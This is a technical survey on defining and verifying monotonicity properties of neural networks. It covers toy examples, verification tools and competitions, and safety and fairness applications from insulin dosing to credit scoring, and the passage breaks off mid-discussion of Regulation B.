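# Monotonicity properties of neural networks: how to define and verify them

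## What a monotonicity property is, and what it means to verify one

A monotonicity property is a requirement that a neural network's output never decrease, or never increase, when one or more chosen inputs increase. A bank that scores loan applications with a network might require that the score never fall when an applicant's income rises. An engineer might require that a predicted braking distance never shrink as speed increases.

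The loan requirement applies to every applicant the bank could meet and to every higher income that applicant could have. If f(x) is the score of application x, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) must hold for any two applications x and x′ that are identical except that x′ has the higher income. Checking this requires some knowledge of what f is.

### What the network computes

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, describes a network as a graph whose nodes each perform a small operation on real numbers. In a feedforward network, values pass from the inputs through one or more hidden layers to the outputs. A typical node multiplies each value it receives by a constant (a weight), adds the products and another constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as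 max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and once they are fixed, the network is an ordinary mathematical function.

A toy loan network is enough to show everything that follows. It has two inputs, income a and debt d, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and two ReLU units:

- h₁ = max(0, a − d)
- h₂ = max(0, a − 4)
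- score f(a, d) = h₁ − 2h₂

A network like this, whose single output is the quantity of interest, is a regressor. A classifier has one output per class, called a score or logit, and the argmax rule chooses the class with the highest score. If a lender's classifier computes 1 for "refuse", 0 for "refer to a human" and 2 for "approve", argmax picks "approve".

Many classifiers also apply softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The three scores above become probabilities of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) calls the largest of these the "confidence". Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it never changes which class ranks first, but it makes each probability depend on all the scores.

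Someone specifying a property can go wrong over how ties are handled and whether the network chooses the highest or lowest score. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, counts every tied class as chosen, while Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, chooses the tied class with the smallest index. The ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, a standard test case, choose the action with the lowest score, so a property written for argmax has the opposite meaning on them.

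### A property of pairs

In the basic definition, a network f with one output is monotone in input i over a domain D if f(x) ≤ f(x′) for all x and x′ in D with xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ and all other inputs equal. The output may stay flat as xᵢ increases, so a network that gives every applicant the same score is monotone, however inaccurate those scores are.

A violation consists of two inputs. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, use the term counterexample pair: x and x′ meet the conditions of the definition, and yet f(x) > f(x′). The toy network has plenty of them. Here is its score for an applicant with a debt of 10,000 dollars (d = 1):

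| Income a | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The applicants (4, 1) and (5, 1) form a counterexample pair, because a raise from 40,000 to 50,000 dollars lowers the score from 3 to 2. The weight −2 causes the drop, since the ReLU function max(0, z) never decreases as z grows. If all the weights were non-negative, raising an input could never lower the score, and there would be nothing to check. Ordinary training doesn't restrict the weights in this way, and a network with negative weights can still be monotone, since two negative weights in a row can cancel.

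Neither score in the pair is wrong on its own. A score of 2 is a perfectly good score, and the applicant who earns 30,000 dollars gets it too. This is the difference between monotonicity and a bound on a single output. Albarghouthi gives an example of such a bound for the collision-avoidance networks: if the other aircraft is more than 55,947 feet away, and the two speeds lie in certain ranges, then the score for doing nothing must be below 1500. One run of the network on one input can refute that. Refuting monotonicity takes two runs and a comparison. In the notation of Albarghouthi's textbook, where a precondition on the inputs comes first and a postcondition on the outputs last, the loan property reads:

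- precondition: a ≤ a′ and d = d′
- runs: r ← f(a, d) and r′ ← f(a′, d′)
- postcondition: r ≤ r′

A hyperproperty is a property that relates several runs of one system, and *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) treats monotonicity as one of its main examples. Verification tools developed around properties of a single run. The first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for writing verification queries, assumed one network with one input and one output, so users who wanted to compare two runs had to merge two copies of the network into a single model file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction by letting a query declare the same network twice, and lists monotonicity among the uses.

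### The whole domain, not a neighbourhood

Most research on verifying networks has concerned local robustness. A local robustness property starts from one known data point, such as a photograph that the network correctly labels as a dog, and requires the label to stay the same under every small change to the image. As Boetius and Leue point out, the known point supplies the class that all its neighbours should receive, so running the network once on a neighbour shows whether that neighbour is a counterexample. However, such a guarantee holds only in small regions around the chosen points.

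The loan requirement covers all applicants, including those nobody has seen yet, rather than only those near a chosen point. A check near existing customers can therefore easily miss a violation. For example, the toy network is monotone within 10,000 dollars of an income of 20,000 dollars, so a check of that range would not reveal the fall above 40,000.

A local property does not always make sense when extended to the whole domain. For example, if *any* two nearby inputs had to receive the same class, the network would have to put every input in one class, because any input can be reached from any other in small steps. To avoid this, Boetius and Leue need either a tolerance on the scores or special rules near the decision boundary. Monotonicity does not have this problem, because many useful functions satisfy it everywhere.

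Still, people do check monotonicity locally, so the word alone is ambiguous. The annual competition for network verifiers includes both versions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark from Collins Aerospace on networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component. Its monotonicity properties consider shifts of 5% to 20% from a given data point. Another benchmark, on networks that estimate the size of database query results or choose video bitrates, compares two inputs and requires the larger output for the larger input. A proof of the Collins kind does not cover components whose sensor readings fall outside the range checked.

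### Testing and verification

Testing means running the network on a finite number of input pairs and comparing the outputs. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, define a test case for monotonicity as a pair of inputs. A failed test disproves monotonicity, because anyone can rerun the network on the two inputs and see the drop, but even a million passed tests do not prove it. For example, a tester who tried incomes of 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 dollars on the toy network, at any debt, would find no drop.

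Verification aims to prove the property for all of the infinitely many pairs. For the toy network, we can do this by hand on part of the domain. When income is at most 40,000 dollars, a − 4 is never positive, so h₂ is zero and the score is max(0, a − d). With d fixed, this cannot fall as a rises, which proves the property for every pair in that range. Verifiers automate this kind of reasoning for networks with thousands of units, which have too many cases to check by hand.

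A verifier's answers are useful only if it is sound and complete, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines these terms. A verifier is sound if all its proofs are valid and all its counterexamples are genuine, so it never approves a network that violates the property. It is complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for every network in finite time.

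A method can be sound without being complete. For example, a crude method might compute only the range of possible scores for each of the two runs. For incomes from 0 to 40,000 dollars and non-negative debts, the toy score lies between 0 and 4, so the method can only establish that f(x′) − f(x) lies between −4 and 4. That is true but does not exclude a drop, so the method returns "unknown" even though the property holds. It does not use the information that both runs share the same debt and that the second has the higher income.

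In practice neither word is a guarantee. Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026, and Ladner and colleagues list eight of them with at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample in the main track. The counts range from 1 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances, to 955 for Agate, an early implementation. These errors occurred even though a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10. The counts may be too low, because for most instances nobody knows the true answer in advance, and the organisers settle disagreements between tools by asking for a valid counterexample. If a tool wrongly declares a property proven and no other tool finds a violation, the error goes unnoticed.

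A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer in finite time, but that time may be too long to be practical. On 60,000 local robustness questions about image classifiers, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

A property proved for the network may also fail in the deployed program. Verifiers often treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds at every step, as Roy and colleagues note. For monotonicity, I expect rounding to matter most where the score is flat, because exact arithmetic gives f(x) = f(x′), which is allowed, and rounding can turn that equality into a tiny drop. Anyone writing a specification who cares about such cases should state how large a drop counts as a violation.

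### Why monotone training data are not enough

Training a network on monotone data does not guarantee that the network will be monotone. Sharma and Wehrheim illustrate this with a table of five bank customers, which records each customer's income, number of children, length of current contract, and size of loan received. In the table, customers with longer contracts always received loans at least as large, and so did customers with higher incomes. Their example model is a decision tree, which classifies through a series of yes-or-no questions. It classifies all five customers correctly, but for a childless customer with an income of 30,000 dollars, it predicts a "high" loan at contract length 9 and a "medium" one at length 10.

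No customer in the table combines a contract shorter than 10 with an income of 30,000 dollars or more, so the tree can predict anything for such people without making a training error. Monotonicity in contract length is defined by comparing people who differ only in contract length. No two of the five customers have the same income, so the table contains no such pair, and the data satisfy the property trivially. Real data sets with many inputs have much the same problem.

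Trained neural networks can violate monotonicity just as the tree does. Sivaraman and colleagues searched for the best ReLU network on each of four public data sets and then looked for violations. On Auto MPG, where a car's predicted miles per gallon should fall with weight, engine displacement and horsepower, up to 50% of the data points formed a counterexample pair with some other input. The highest figure on any of the four data sets was 98%. These data are noisy, so the experiment does not show what would happen with perfectly monotone training data. It does show that a good fit to data from a domain where monotonicity is expected does not establish that the network is monotonic.

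### What the specifier has to decide

"The score must not fall when income rises" leaves several things open, and a verifier needs all of them.

Whoever specifies the property has to say which inputs change and in which direction. A bank, for example, may want an output that is non-decreasing in income and non-increasing in debt. The definition above holds all other inputs equal (weak monotonicity), whereas a strong version lets them change freely. A network can easily satisfy the weak version and fail the strong one. The property can constrain the score of a class (total monotonicity) or only the decision that argmax makes from the scores (argmax monotonicity).

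The domain is the easiest of these to forget. Wurm's 2025 definitions cover all real-valued inputs, which for a loan network would include negative incomes. Sivaraman and colleagues use a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, and they warn that an arbitrary counterexample may still lie far from any realistic data. Wurm's 2026 definition accepts any domain that linear inequalities can describe, so it can exclude impossible combinations of values, such as an applicant aged 20 with 30 years of employment, as well as impossible single values. Too wide a domain produces violations that no customer will ever meet, but a proof over too narrow a domain leaves out real customers. For example, the toy network is provably monotone in income up to 40,000 dollars, yet the applicant who earns 50,000 is still worse off for the raise.

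## Safety reasons for requiring monotonicity

Engineers require monotonicity for two main reasons. In some applications, they already know from physics or biology which way the output should move when an input increases, so a network whose output moves the other way has learned a false relationship. Monotonicity also lets them bound the network's output over a whole region of inputs with a single run, which they cannot do by testing alone.

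### When a known law fixes the direction

Suppose that, under some law, a quantity never falls when an input rises, but a network's prediction of it falls by D between two inputs that the law covers. Then at least one of the two predictions is wrong by D/2 or more, because if both errors were smaller, the true values would also fall. An engineer can work this out without knowing the true value at either input.

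Monotonicity can matter for safety in networks that predict blood glucose. In type 1 diabetes, the body destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets other cells take up glucose from the blood. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and an algorithm that chooses the dose, and some proposed algorithms rely on a neural network's glucose predictions. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) requires that the network's output, the predicted glucose level, never rise when insulin increases and the other inputs stay the same. If a network violates this requirement, the algorithm might give insulin to raise glucose that is already low, which can cause coma or death.

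Three small ReLU networks, trained on clinical trial data, used the glucose readings and insulin doses of the past 30 minutes to predict glucose 60 minutes ahead. The first had an ordinary structure. The second processed glucose and insulin separately in its first layer. The third did the same, but also had constraints on the signs of its weights that guarantee monotonicity in insulin.

| Network | Root-mean-square error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% of the true value | Insulin requirement |
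|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46 | 63% | violated |
| Split | 47 | 62% | violated |
| Split, with sign constraints | 46 | 61% | proved |

To check the requirement, Kushner and colleagues raised one insulin input at a time by up to 0.1 units and used an optimisation solver to find the largest resulting change in the prediction. The search covered all glucose histories between 40 and 400 mg/dL that changed by at most 25 mg/dL every five minutes. In the split network, an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the prediction by about 25 mg/dL.

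The solver's first counterexample was unrealistic, with glucose jumping back and forth between 176 and 151 mg/dL, so a second search used 10,800 glucose histories from real patients. It found violations almost as large. In one case, the patient's glucose had just fallen to a dangerously low 43 mg/dL, and increasing an earlier insulin dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the predicted glucose from 181 to 208 mg/dL.

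The D/2 argument proves an error of only about 13 mg/dL for this pair, far below the split network's typical error of 47. That helps explain why the accuracy figures in the table do not distinguish the safe network from the unsafe ones. However, a dosing algorithm compares predictions for different doses, so even a small error in the wrong direction can make it choose the wrong dose.

Kushner and colleagues suggest that meals explain the monotonicity violations. People take large doses of insulin before eating, and the food then raises their glucose, but the network's inputs include only the insulin. This fits their finding that violations were smaller at high glucose levels, when people often take insulin without eating. But they did not test the explanation directly, and they had already removed sequences with a meal between the inputs and the predicted time. Any effect of meals must therefore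 come from earlier meals or unrecorded ones.

*A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) cites the study when discussing the risk that data-driven models will treat patterns as causal unless their designers constrain them.

### How one corner bounds a whole box

A numerical example illustrates the second reason. Suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed and the downhill gradient of the road, and someone has proved that the prediction never falls when either input rises. The car's sensors have a range of 80 metres. An engineer wants to know whether the prediction can exceed 80 metres for any speed from 20 to 30 metres per second and any gradient from 0% to 10%.

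These ranges form a box with infinitely many points, but one run is enough. At the highest corner, (30, 10), the network predicts 78 metres. Now take any other point, such as (24, 3), where it predicts 45 metres:

- Raise the speed to 30 and keep the gradient at 3%. The prediction cannot fall, and here it becomes 69.
- Raise the gradient to 10% and keep the speed at 30. The prediction again cannot fall, and it becomes 78.

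The same two steps apply to every point in the box, so f(x₁, x₂) ≤ f(30, x₂) ≤ f(30, 10) = 78. This bound is exact because the corner (30, 10) belongs to the box. If the network had predicted 83 metres there, that corner would have violated the limit. Similarly, the lowest corner gives the minimum.

Tyre grip shortens the stopping distance, so if it were a third input to the network, the worst corner would have the lowest grip. If the network were monotone only in speed, the engineer would have to check every gradient, but only at 30 metres per second.

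Without monotonicity, the scores at the corners don't bound the scores at the points between them. For a debt of 10,000 dollars, the toy loan network gives a score of 2 to an income of 30,000 dollars and a score of 1 to an income of 60,000, but a score of 3 to an income of 40,000.

The corner argument can also bound the network's error, because the true stopping distance rises with speed and gradient too. Suppose test drives measure 48 metres at (25, 4) and 53 metres at (26, 5), where the network predicts 49 and 52. In the small box between these points, the true distance lies between 48 and 53 metres and the prediction between 49 and 52, so the error is at most 4 metres. Measurements at 121 grid points, one for each combination of whole-number speed and gradient, would bound the error over the whole original box. The number of measurements grows quickly as inputs are added. Seven inputs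 with eleven values each would require more than 19 million, although bounding the output alone would still take only one run of the network.

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply the same idea to much larger systems, certifying that a system such as a road network never reaches an unsafe state. They assume that a higher state now never leads to a lower state later, and that any state above an unsafe one is also unsafe. They then train a network, monotone by design, to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones, and need to check it only at the boundaries of finitely many cells. The method worked on a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659, while competing methods failed to converge or ran out of memory. The certificates depend on the real system being monotone, which the researchers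 assume from prior knowledge, such as physical laws.

The corner argument also works only if the corner lies in the domain where monotonicity holds. Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, points out that aircraft sensor readings are often strongly correlated, so a box built from the range of each input contains combinations that never occur, and counterexamples there are meaningless for certification. Liu proposes using the convex hull of the data instead, which is the smallest convex region containing all the data points. This makes counterexamples more realistic, but a hull may have no highest corner. For example, if nobody in the data drives fast on steep roads, (30, 10) lies outside the hull, and a proof of monotonicity on the hull does not justify the bound of 78 metres. The engineer could prove monotonicity on the surrounding box instead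 and accept a bound that may be higher than necessary.

### Attackers who can only add

The corner argument also works against an adversary. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that label programs as malicious or benign. Attackers can easily add certain features to a program, but removing them might stop it from working. The researchers therefore required that adding features never change a "malicious" verdict to "benign", a requirement that, unlike the glucose one, protects a decision.

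If a monotonic malware detector flags a program, it also flags every version an attacker could make by adding features. For a program that lacks 20 of the features, checking the original is therefore enough to establish the result for more than a million versions. An attacker can still escape detection by removing features, so the guarantee makes evasion harder but not impossible.

Incer and colleagues used boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, rather than a neural network. They enforced monotonicity during training and left out features that attackers can freely increase or decrease. The classifier detected 62% of malware at a 1% false positive rate, a detection rate about 13% lower than an unrestricted classifier's.

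Microsoft adopted the idea in late 2018 for its Defender antivirus service, using logistic regression, a simpler kind of model. Its monotone models also detected less malware overall than ordinary ones, so the company ran both kinds together. One monotone model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that the other models missed.

### Two checks on airborne systems

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a study of how formal verification could support the approval of machine learning in aircraft. Its test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings to help ground crews plan maintenance. Wear does not reverse on its own, so stronger signs of wear should never increase the estimate.

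Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, formalised the requirement and published the networks and queries. Ladner and colleagues describe three convolutional networks with 400 to 800 inputs and 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. These networks apply the same small filters across a series of sensor readings. A script picks random points from the test data for the local monotonicity properties.

According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the study provided concrete evidence that formal methods can help verify such a network, but the tools need to scale better before they can handle high-dimensional models. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) lists monotonicity among the properties checked. Neither summary reports how many monotonicity properties the tools proved or refuted. The benchmark remained in use after the project ended, and its 62 instances in the 2026 verifier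 competition cover monotonicity, robustness and limits on the output.

ForMuLA also links formal methods to objectives in the second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, which concern stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. Cofer explains that stability means small disturbances around the training data do not cause large changes in the output, while robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the intended operating conditions. A network can meet both objectives even if its output changes gradually in the wrong direction as an input changes. Monotonicity therefore belongs under intended behaviour, and the developer has to justify it for the particular function. For example, *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning* (Ducoffe, Gabreau et al., 2024) describes monotonicity as paramount for the safety of an aircraft braking-distance estimator.

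EASA has since begun to turn its guidance into rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes a general framework for systems that assist or collaborate with humans. EASA presents this first proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. It plans a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

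The other airborne system is a wildfire detector that Elbit Systems developed for infrared cameras on aircraft. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) studied it in *veriFIRE*. One network picks out suspicious patches of the image, and another scores each patch. The system raises an alert when a score exceeds a threshold. A stronger fire signal must never weaken detection.

To state this precisely, they took a real background b without a fire and added a fire pattern t, multiplied by an intensity s. They required f(b + s·t) ≥ f(b + t) for every s from 1 to 2. The scoring network has 1,250 inputs, but they placed a layer in front of it that computes b + s·t, so the verifier had to consider only one input, s.

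The verifier α,β-CROWN decided all 2,011 queries, each within five minutes. It proved the property in 1,134 cases and found a counterexample in the other 877, or 44%. Each proof covers only one background and one fire pattern, so it does not guarantee the property for other backgrounds the aircraft may encounter.

The property requires only that the score at each higher intensity, up to 2, be no lower than the score at intensity 1. Scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 at intensities 1, 1.5 and 2 would therefore satisfy it, even though the score drops between 1.5 and 2. The property still guarantees that if the system detects the fire at intensity 1, it also detects it at every higher intensity up to 2. A counterexample is not necessarily a missed fire, because a drop from 0.95 to 0.94 violates the property but leaves the score above a threshold of 0.5. Refaeli and colleagues do not report how many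 of the 877 drops crossed the threshold. They use the counterexamples to identify problematic backgrounds and guide retraining.

Their other experiment shows how the lack of monotonicity makes verification harder. They tried to prove that the score stays above the threshold for every position of the fire within a pixel, every plausible amount of sensor blur, and every intensity in a given range. The verifier failed to decide 1,251 of these queries within four hours each. If the score always rose with intensity, the lowest intensity would be the worst case, and they would not need to check any others. The 877 counterexamples mean that the engineers cannot rely on this shortcut.

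### When the requirement itself is wrong

Some relations have no fixed direction. A car uses less fuel per kilometre as it speeds up from low speeds, then more again at motorway speeds. Other relations reverse when a second input changes. More ventilation cools a 20°C room when the outside air is at 10°C, but warms it when the outside air is at 30°C. Alavi and colleagues note that many important real systems are not monotone, because some of their variables inhibit or compete with each other.

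If an engineer requires monotonicity anyway, the requirement forces prediction errors, by the D/2 argument. Suppose a car uses 9 litres per 100 kilometres at 30 km/h and 5 litres at 70 km/h. Any network whose prediction never falls with speed must be wrong by at least 2 litres at at least one of these speeds. An accurate network would fail the monotonicity check, and changing it to pass would make it less accurate.

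It is best to catch a wrong monotonicity requirement before training. The engineer can write down why the output should rise or fall with the input, then check whether that direction could change at either end of the input's range or at extreme values of the other inputs. For example, a bearing's remaining life normally shrinks over time, but it may grow when a mechanic replaces the lubricant. A requirement that the estimated life never rise over time would then be wrong unless it excluded maintenance.

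Experiments that change one input and hold the others fixed can test whether a monotonicity requirement has the right direction. Ordinary records are less reliable because a hidden cause can reverse the apparent direction. For example, if patients took more insulin with larger meals, their records might show higher glucose at higher doses. An engineer who trusted those records might conclude that insulin raises glucose and abandon a correct requirement.

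Counterexamples from a verifier can also reveal that the requirement is wrong. The engineer can measure or simulate the real quantity at both inputs of a counterexample pair. If it also moves against the requirement, the requirement is wrong, but if it moves as required, the network is wrong. Many counterexamples on one side of a value may mean that the real relationship changes direction there, but they may also reflect a gap in the data. For example, Kushner and colleagues found larger violations at low and normal glucose levels than at high ones, even though insulin lowers glucose at all of them.

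A large loss of accuracy after imposing monotonicity is a weaker sign that the required direction is wrong. The glucose network lost almost no accuracy. The malware classifier lost more, but it also used fewer features, so its loss does not show that the direction was wrong.

The engineer can often narrow the requirement instead of dropping it. For the room, it could apply only when the air outside is no warmer than the air inside. For fuel consumption, the requirement could be that the prediction never rises with speed below 70 km/h and never falls with speed above it. The corner argument then needs two runs instead of one, because the highest prediction between 30 and 120 km/h must occur at one of the two ends. If the engineer knows only that the turning point lies between 60 and 80 km/h, the requirement should exclude that range, and a separate check has to bound the prediction there.

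## Fairness reasons for requiring monotonicity

The fairness argument for monotonicity rests on a judgement about how to treat people, whereas the safety arguments rest on facts about the world, such as insulin lowering blood glucose. The judgement is that nobody should do worse because they are better in a respect that counts in their favour. In the toy loan network, an applicant's score falls from 3 to 2 when her income rises from 40,000 to 50,000 dollars. If the bank treats income as a merit, she can fairly complain, even if people earning 50,000 dollars defaulted slightly more often in the bank's records than people earning 40,000.

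An engineer who discovers that a physical relation is not monotone should narrow or drop the requirement. Someone who requires monotonicity for fairness may keep it even when the data contradict it, and accept the prediction errors, because the data may reflect past discrimination or because the penalty a non-monotone model would impose would be wrong even if it were accurate.

### Penalising a merit

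Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, argue from moral philosophy. Most mathematical definitions of fairness are consequentialist, meaning that they judge actions by their results, because they compare average outcomes between groups. Deontological ethics instead judges actions by rules, and monotonicity is a rule about how a model may respond to one person's inputs. Wang and Gupta use it to express the principles that a model should not penalise good attributes and that it should favour the less fortunate when nothing else relevant differs.

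One formal fairness condition applies the basic definition of monotonicity, with all other inputs held fixed, to an input of ethical interest such as age or income. The model's higher scores bring a benefit, such as a scholarship.

One example is a model that scores résumés by years of experience. The training data contain age discrimination, so the best-fitting curve falls for candidates with long careers. A monotone curve fits these data less well and would also do worse on test data with the same bias. A loss of accuracy is therefore a weaker objection to a monotonicity requirement based on fairness than to one based on physics.

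Wang and Gupta also looked for violations in models trained on real data, using the records of 27,234 law students. The models used undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, to predict who would pass the bar exam. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, a neural network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 as more likely to pass than those with 3.5. Among students with a grade average of 2.5, it rated those with an LSAT score of 10 as more likely to pass than those with 15. Few students had such combinations of results, so the network had little training data for them.

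To measure how much preventing violations reduces predictive performance, they trained generalised additive models with and without monotonicity constraints. These models add up a separate curve for each input. The table gives results on test data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Prediction | Inputs | Unconstrained | Monotone |
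|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the bar exam (accuracy) | 2 | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit card default (accuracy) | 2 | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Credit card default (accuracy) | 24 | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| Success of a school funding appeal (AUC) | 2 | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| Success of a school funding appeal (AUC) | 28 | 0.746 | 0.746 |

The bar exam figures are weak evidence because 94.86% of the students passed, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would do almost as well. The funding result, which comes from 619,327 appeals by teachers on DonorsChoose.org, is better evidence. The constraints made that model favour poorer schools and projects that reach more pupils.

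The credit data cover 30,000 card users in Taiwan. Only 122 of the training examples were users three or more months behind on a payment, and the unconstrained two-input model predicted fewer defaults at five or six months overdue than at two or three. Using it for credit scoring would have rewarded people for staying in arrears. With all 24 inputs, the constraints lowered test accuracy by 1.16 percentage points, or about 70 of the 6,000 test users, which Wang and Gupta attribute to the randomness of the sample. If both models were tested on the same users, their predictions would have to differ for some 1,200 of them for chance to produce so large a gap even one time in twenty, so the constraints may well have made the model less accurate.

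### Resentment, and how group fairness can cause it

Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, start from the complaint a rejected applicant might make. They separate protected attributes, such as race or gender, from the other inputs, and define two kinds of resentment:

- Class resentment: the person would have received a higher score with a different protected attribute and the same other inputs.
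- Score resentment: the person received a lower score than someone with objectively worse inputs would have received.

A model is "monotonically fair" if no possible person would have received a better outcome by belonging to a different protected group with the same qualifications, or by having worse qualifications in the same group. Cole and Williamson achieve this by leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs and ensuring that the score never falls when a qualification improves.

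Their synthetic example shows that trying to equalise groups can itself create a violation. A classifier must admit a fixed expected number of applicants and maximise their later performance, which a single test score predicts almost perfectly. The majority group makes up 60% of applicants, and its scores vary more than the minority's, so it has most of the very high scores. Without a fairness requirement, the classifier admits everyone who scores above 1, which gives the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of admission.

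A penalty for unequal admission rates reduces this odds ratio to 1.13. However, applicants who score between 0.9 and 4.0 then have a lower chance of admission than applicants who score exactly 0.9. Minority applicants are still fairly common around 0.9 but rare at higher scores, so admitting people near 0.9 is an easy way to balance the groups. Also requiring monotonicity removes the anomaly and gives a ratio of 1.11. The highest scorers become less certain of admission, while people with lower scores gain a chance.

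The same thing happened with real law school data, in which women tended to have higher grades and lower LSAT scores than men. When Cole and Williamson trained an unconstrained network with a heavy weight on equal outcomes, it gave higher ratings to lower LSAT scores among applicants with high grades, so some applicants could have improved their chances by doing worse on the test.

Cole and Williamson repeated the comparison on 1,000 German credit applicants and on 6,150 criminal defendants from the COMPAS data set, for whom the networks predicted reoffending. For each data set they trained 100 networks of each type, with different weights on group fairness. At a given level of inequality between groups, the monotone networks were about as accurate as the others or slightly less so.

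They measured resentment by counting people in the test data who scored below a worse-qualified peer. This method misses most violations when there are many inputs. In the German data, two applicants had to match on 51 attributes to be compared, so a low count there is weak evidence that a network is fair.

Checking one person's inputs separately can also miss violations of monotonicity. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) trained a network on COMPAS data to predict the risk of reoffending, with a penalty for non-monotone behaviour in four inputs. For one defendant, the predicted risk moved in the right direction when they varied each of the four inputs separately. But a hypothetical defendant with equal or lower values for all four inputs, and otherwise identical, had a higher predicted risk. The separate checks held the other three inputs at the first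 defendant's values, so they missed a violation that appeared only when several inputs changed together.

### Monotonicity, counterfactual fairness and individual fairness

Researchers have proposed other conditions on how a model treats individuals. Write m for a merit, a for a protected attribute and x for all other inputs. Then three conditions on a score f are:

- Monotonicity in a merit: if m ≤ m′, then f(x, m, a) ≤ f(x, m′, a).
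- Counterfactual fairness, in its simplest form: f(x, m, a) = f(x, m, a′) for any two values a and a′.
- Individual fairness: |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ D(u, v) for any two people u and v, where D measures how much they differ in relevant respects.

The original form of counterfactual fairness is causal. As Wang and Gupta describe it, the comparison holds fixed only the inputs that do not causally depend on the protected attribute. If a person's sex affects her income, for example, the comparison changes both. A network that never receives sex as an input passes the simple test but can still fail the causal one. Wurm finds that, in theory, counterfactual fairness is as hard to check as monotonicity.

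The toy loan network satisfies the simple counterfactual condition, because income and debt are its only inputs. It also satisfies individual fairness for a reasonable choice of D. Its score changes by at most 2 points per 10,000 dollars of income and 1 point per 10,000 dollars of debt, so D can be the sum of these two amounts. But the score still drops by one point for the applicant who gets a raise, so neither condition prevents a network from penalizing people for a merit.

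Monotonicity does not guarantee the other two either. A lender that approves everyone with an income of at least 40,000 dollars and refuses everyone else has a monotone rule, but the rule treats applicants earning 39,999 and 40,000 dollars as differently as possible. If a lender's score is monotone in income, adding one point to every man's score keeps it monotone but is unfair to women.

Individual fairness limits how much two applicants' scores can differ, while monotonicity limits which of them can score higher. Individual fairness also requires someone to choose a distance D between any two applicants. Cole and Williamson count it as a practical advantage of monotonicity that it needs only a ranking of the values of each merit. If D ignores the protected attribute, two people who differ only in that attribute are at distance zero and must receive the same score, so individual fairness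 implies the simple form of counterfactual fairness.

Monotonicity can also express the requirement that a protected attribute have no effect on the score when the other inputs, x and m, stay fixed. If the attribute is coded as, for example, 0 for men and 1 for women, requiring that the score never fall when the attribute rises gives f(x, m, 0) ≤ f(x, m, 1). Also requiring that the score never rise gives f(x, m, 0) ≥ f(x, m, 1). Together, these requirements make the two scores equal for every x and m.

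The argument works for any number of values, because each pair of values is subject to both inequalities, and the values can be numbered in any order. A tool that checks monotonicity can therefore check this kind of fairness in two runs, one for each direction. Imposing only one direction lets the score favour one group but never the other, which is how Wang and Gupta favour poorer schools.

### What the law requires of a credit score

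US credit law uses both the two-sided and the one-sided form. Regulation B, written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a creditor may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, except where another law permits or requires it. These attributes must therefore have no effect as inputs to a score.

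A statistically sound scoring system may use age to predict repayment, but it may not assign a negative value to the age of an elderly applicant (62 or older). According to the official comments, a system that gives points for age must give elderly applicants at least as many points as it gives the most favoured younger group.

For a network, a natural translation compares two applicants who are alike except that one is under 62 and the other is not. The older applicant's score must be at least as high. This is a monotonicity property whose input order compares ages only across the line at 62. It is much weaker than monotonicity in age, as these invented points show:

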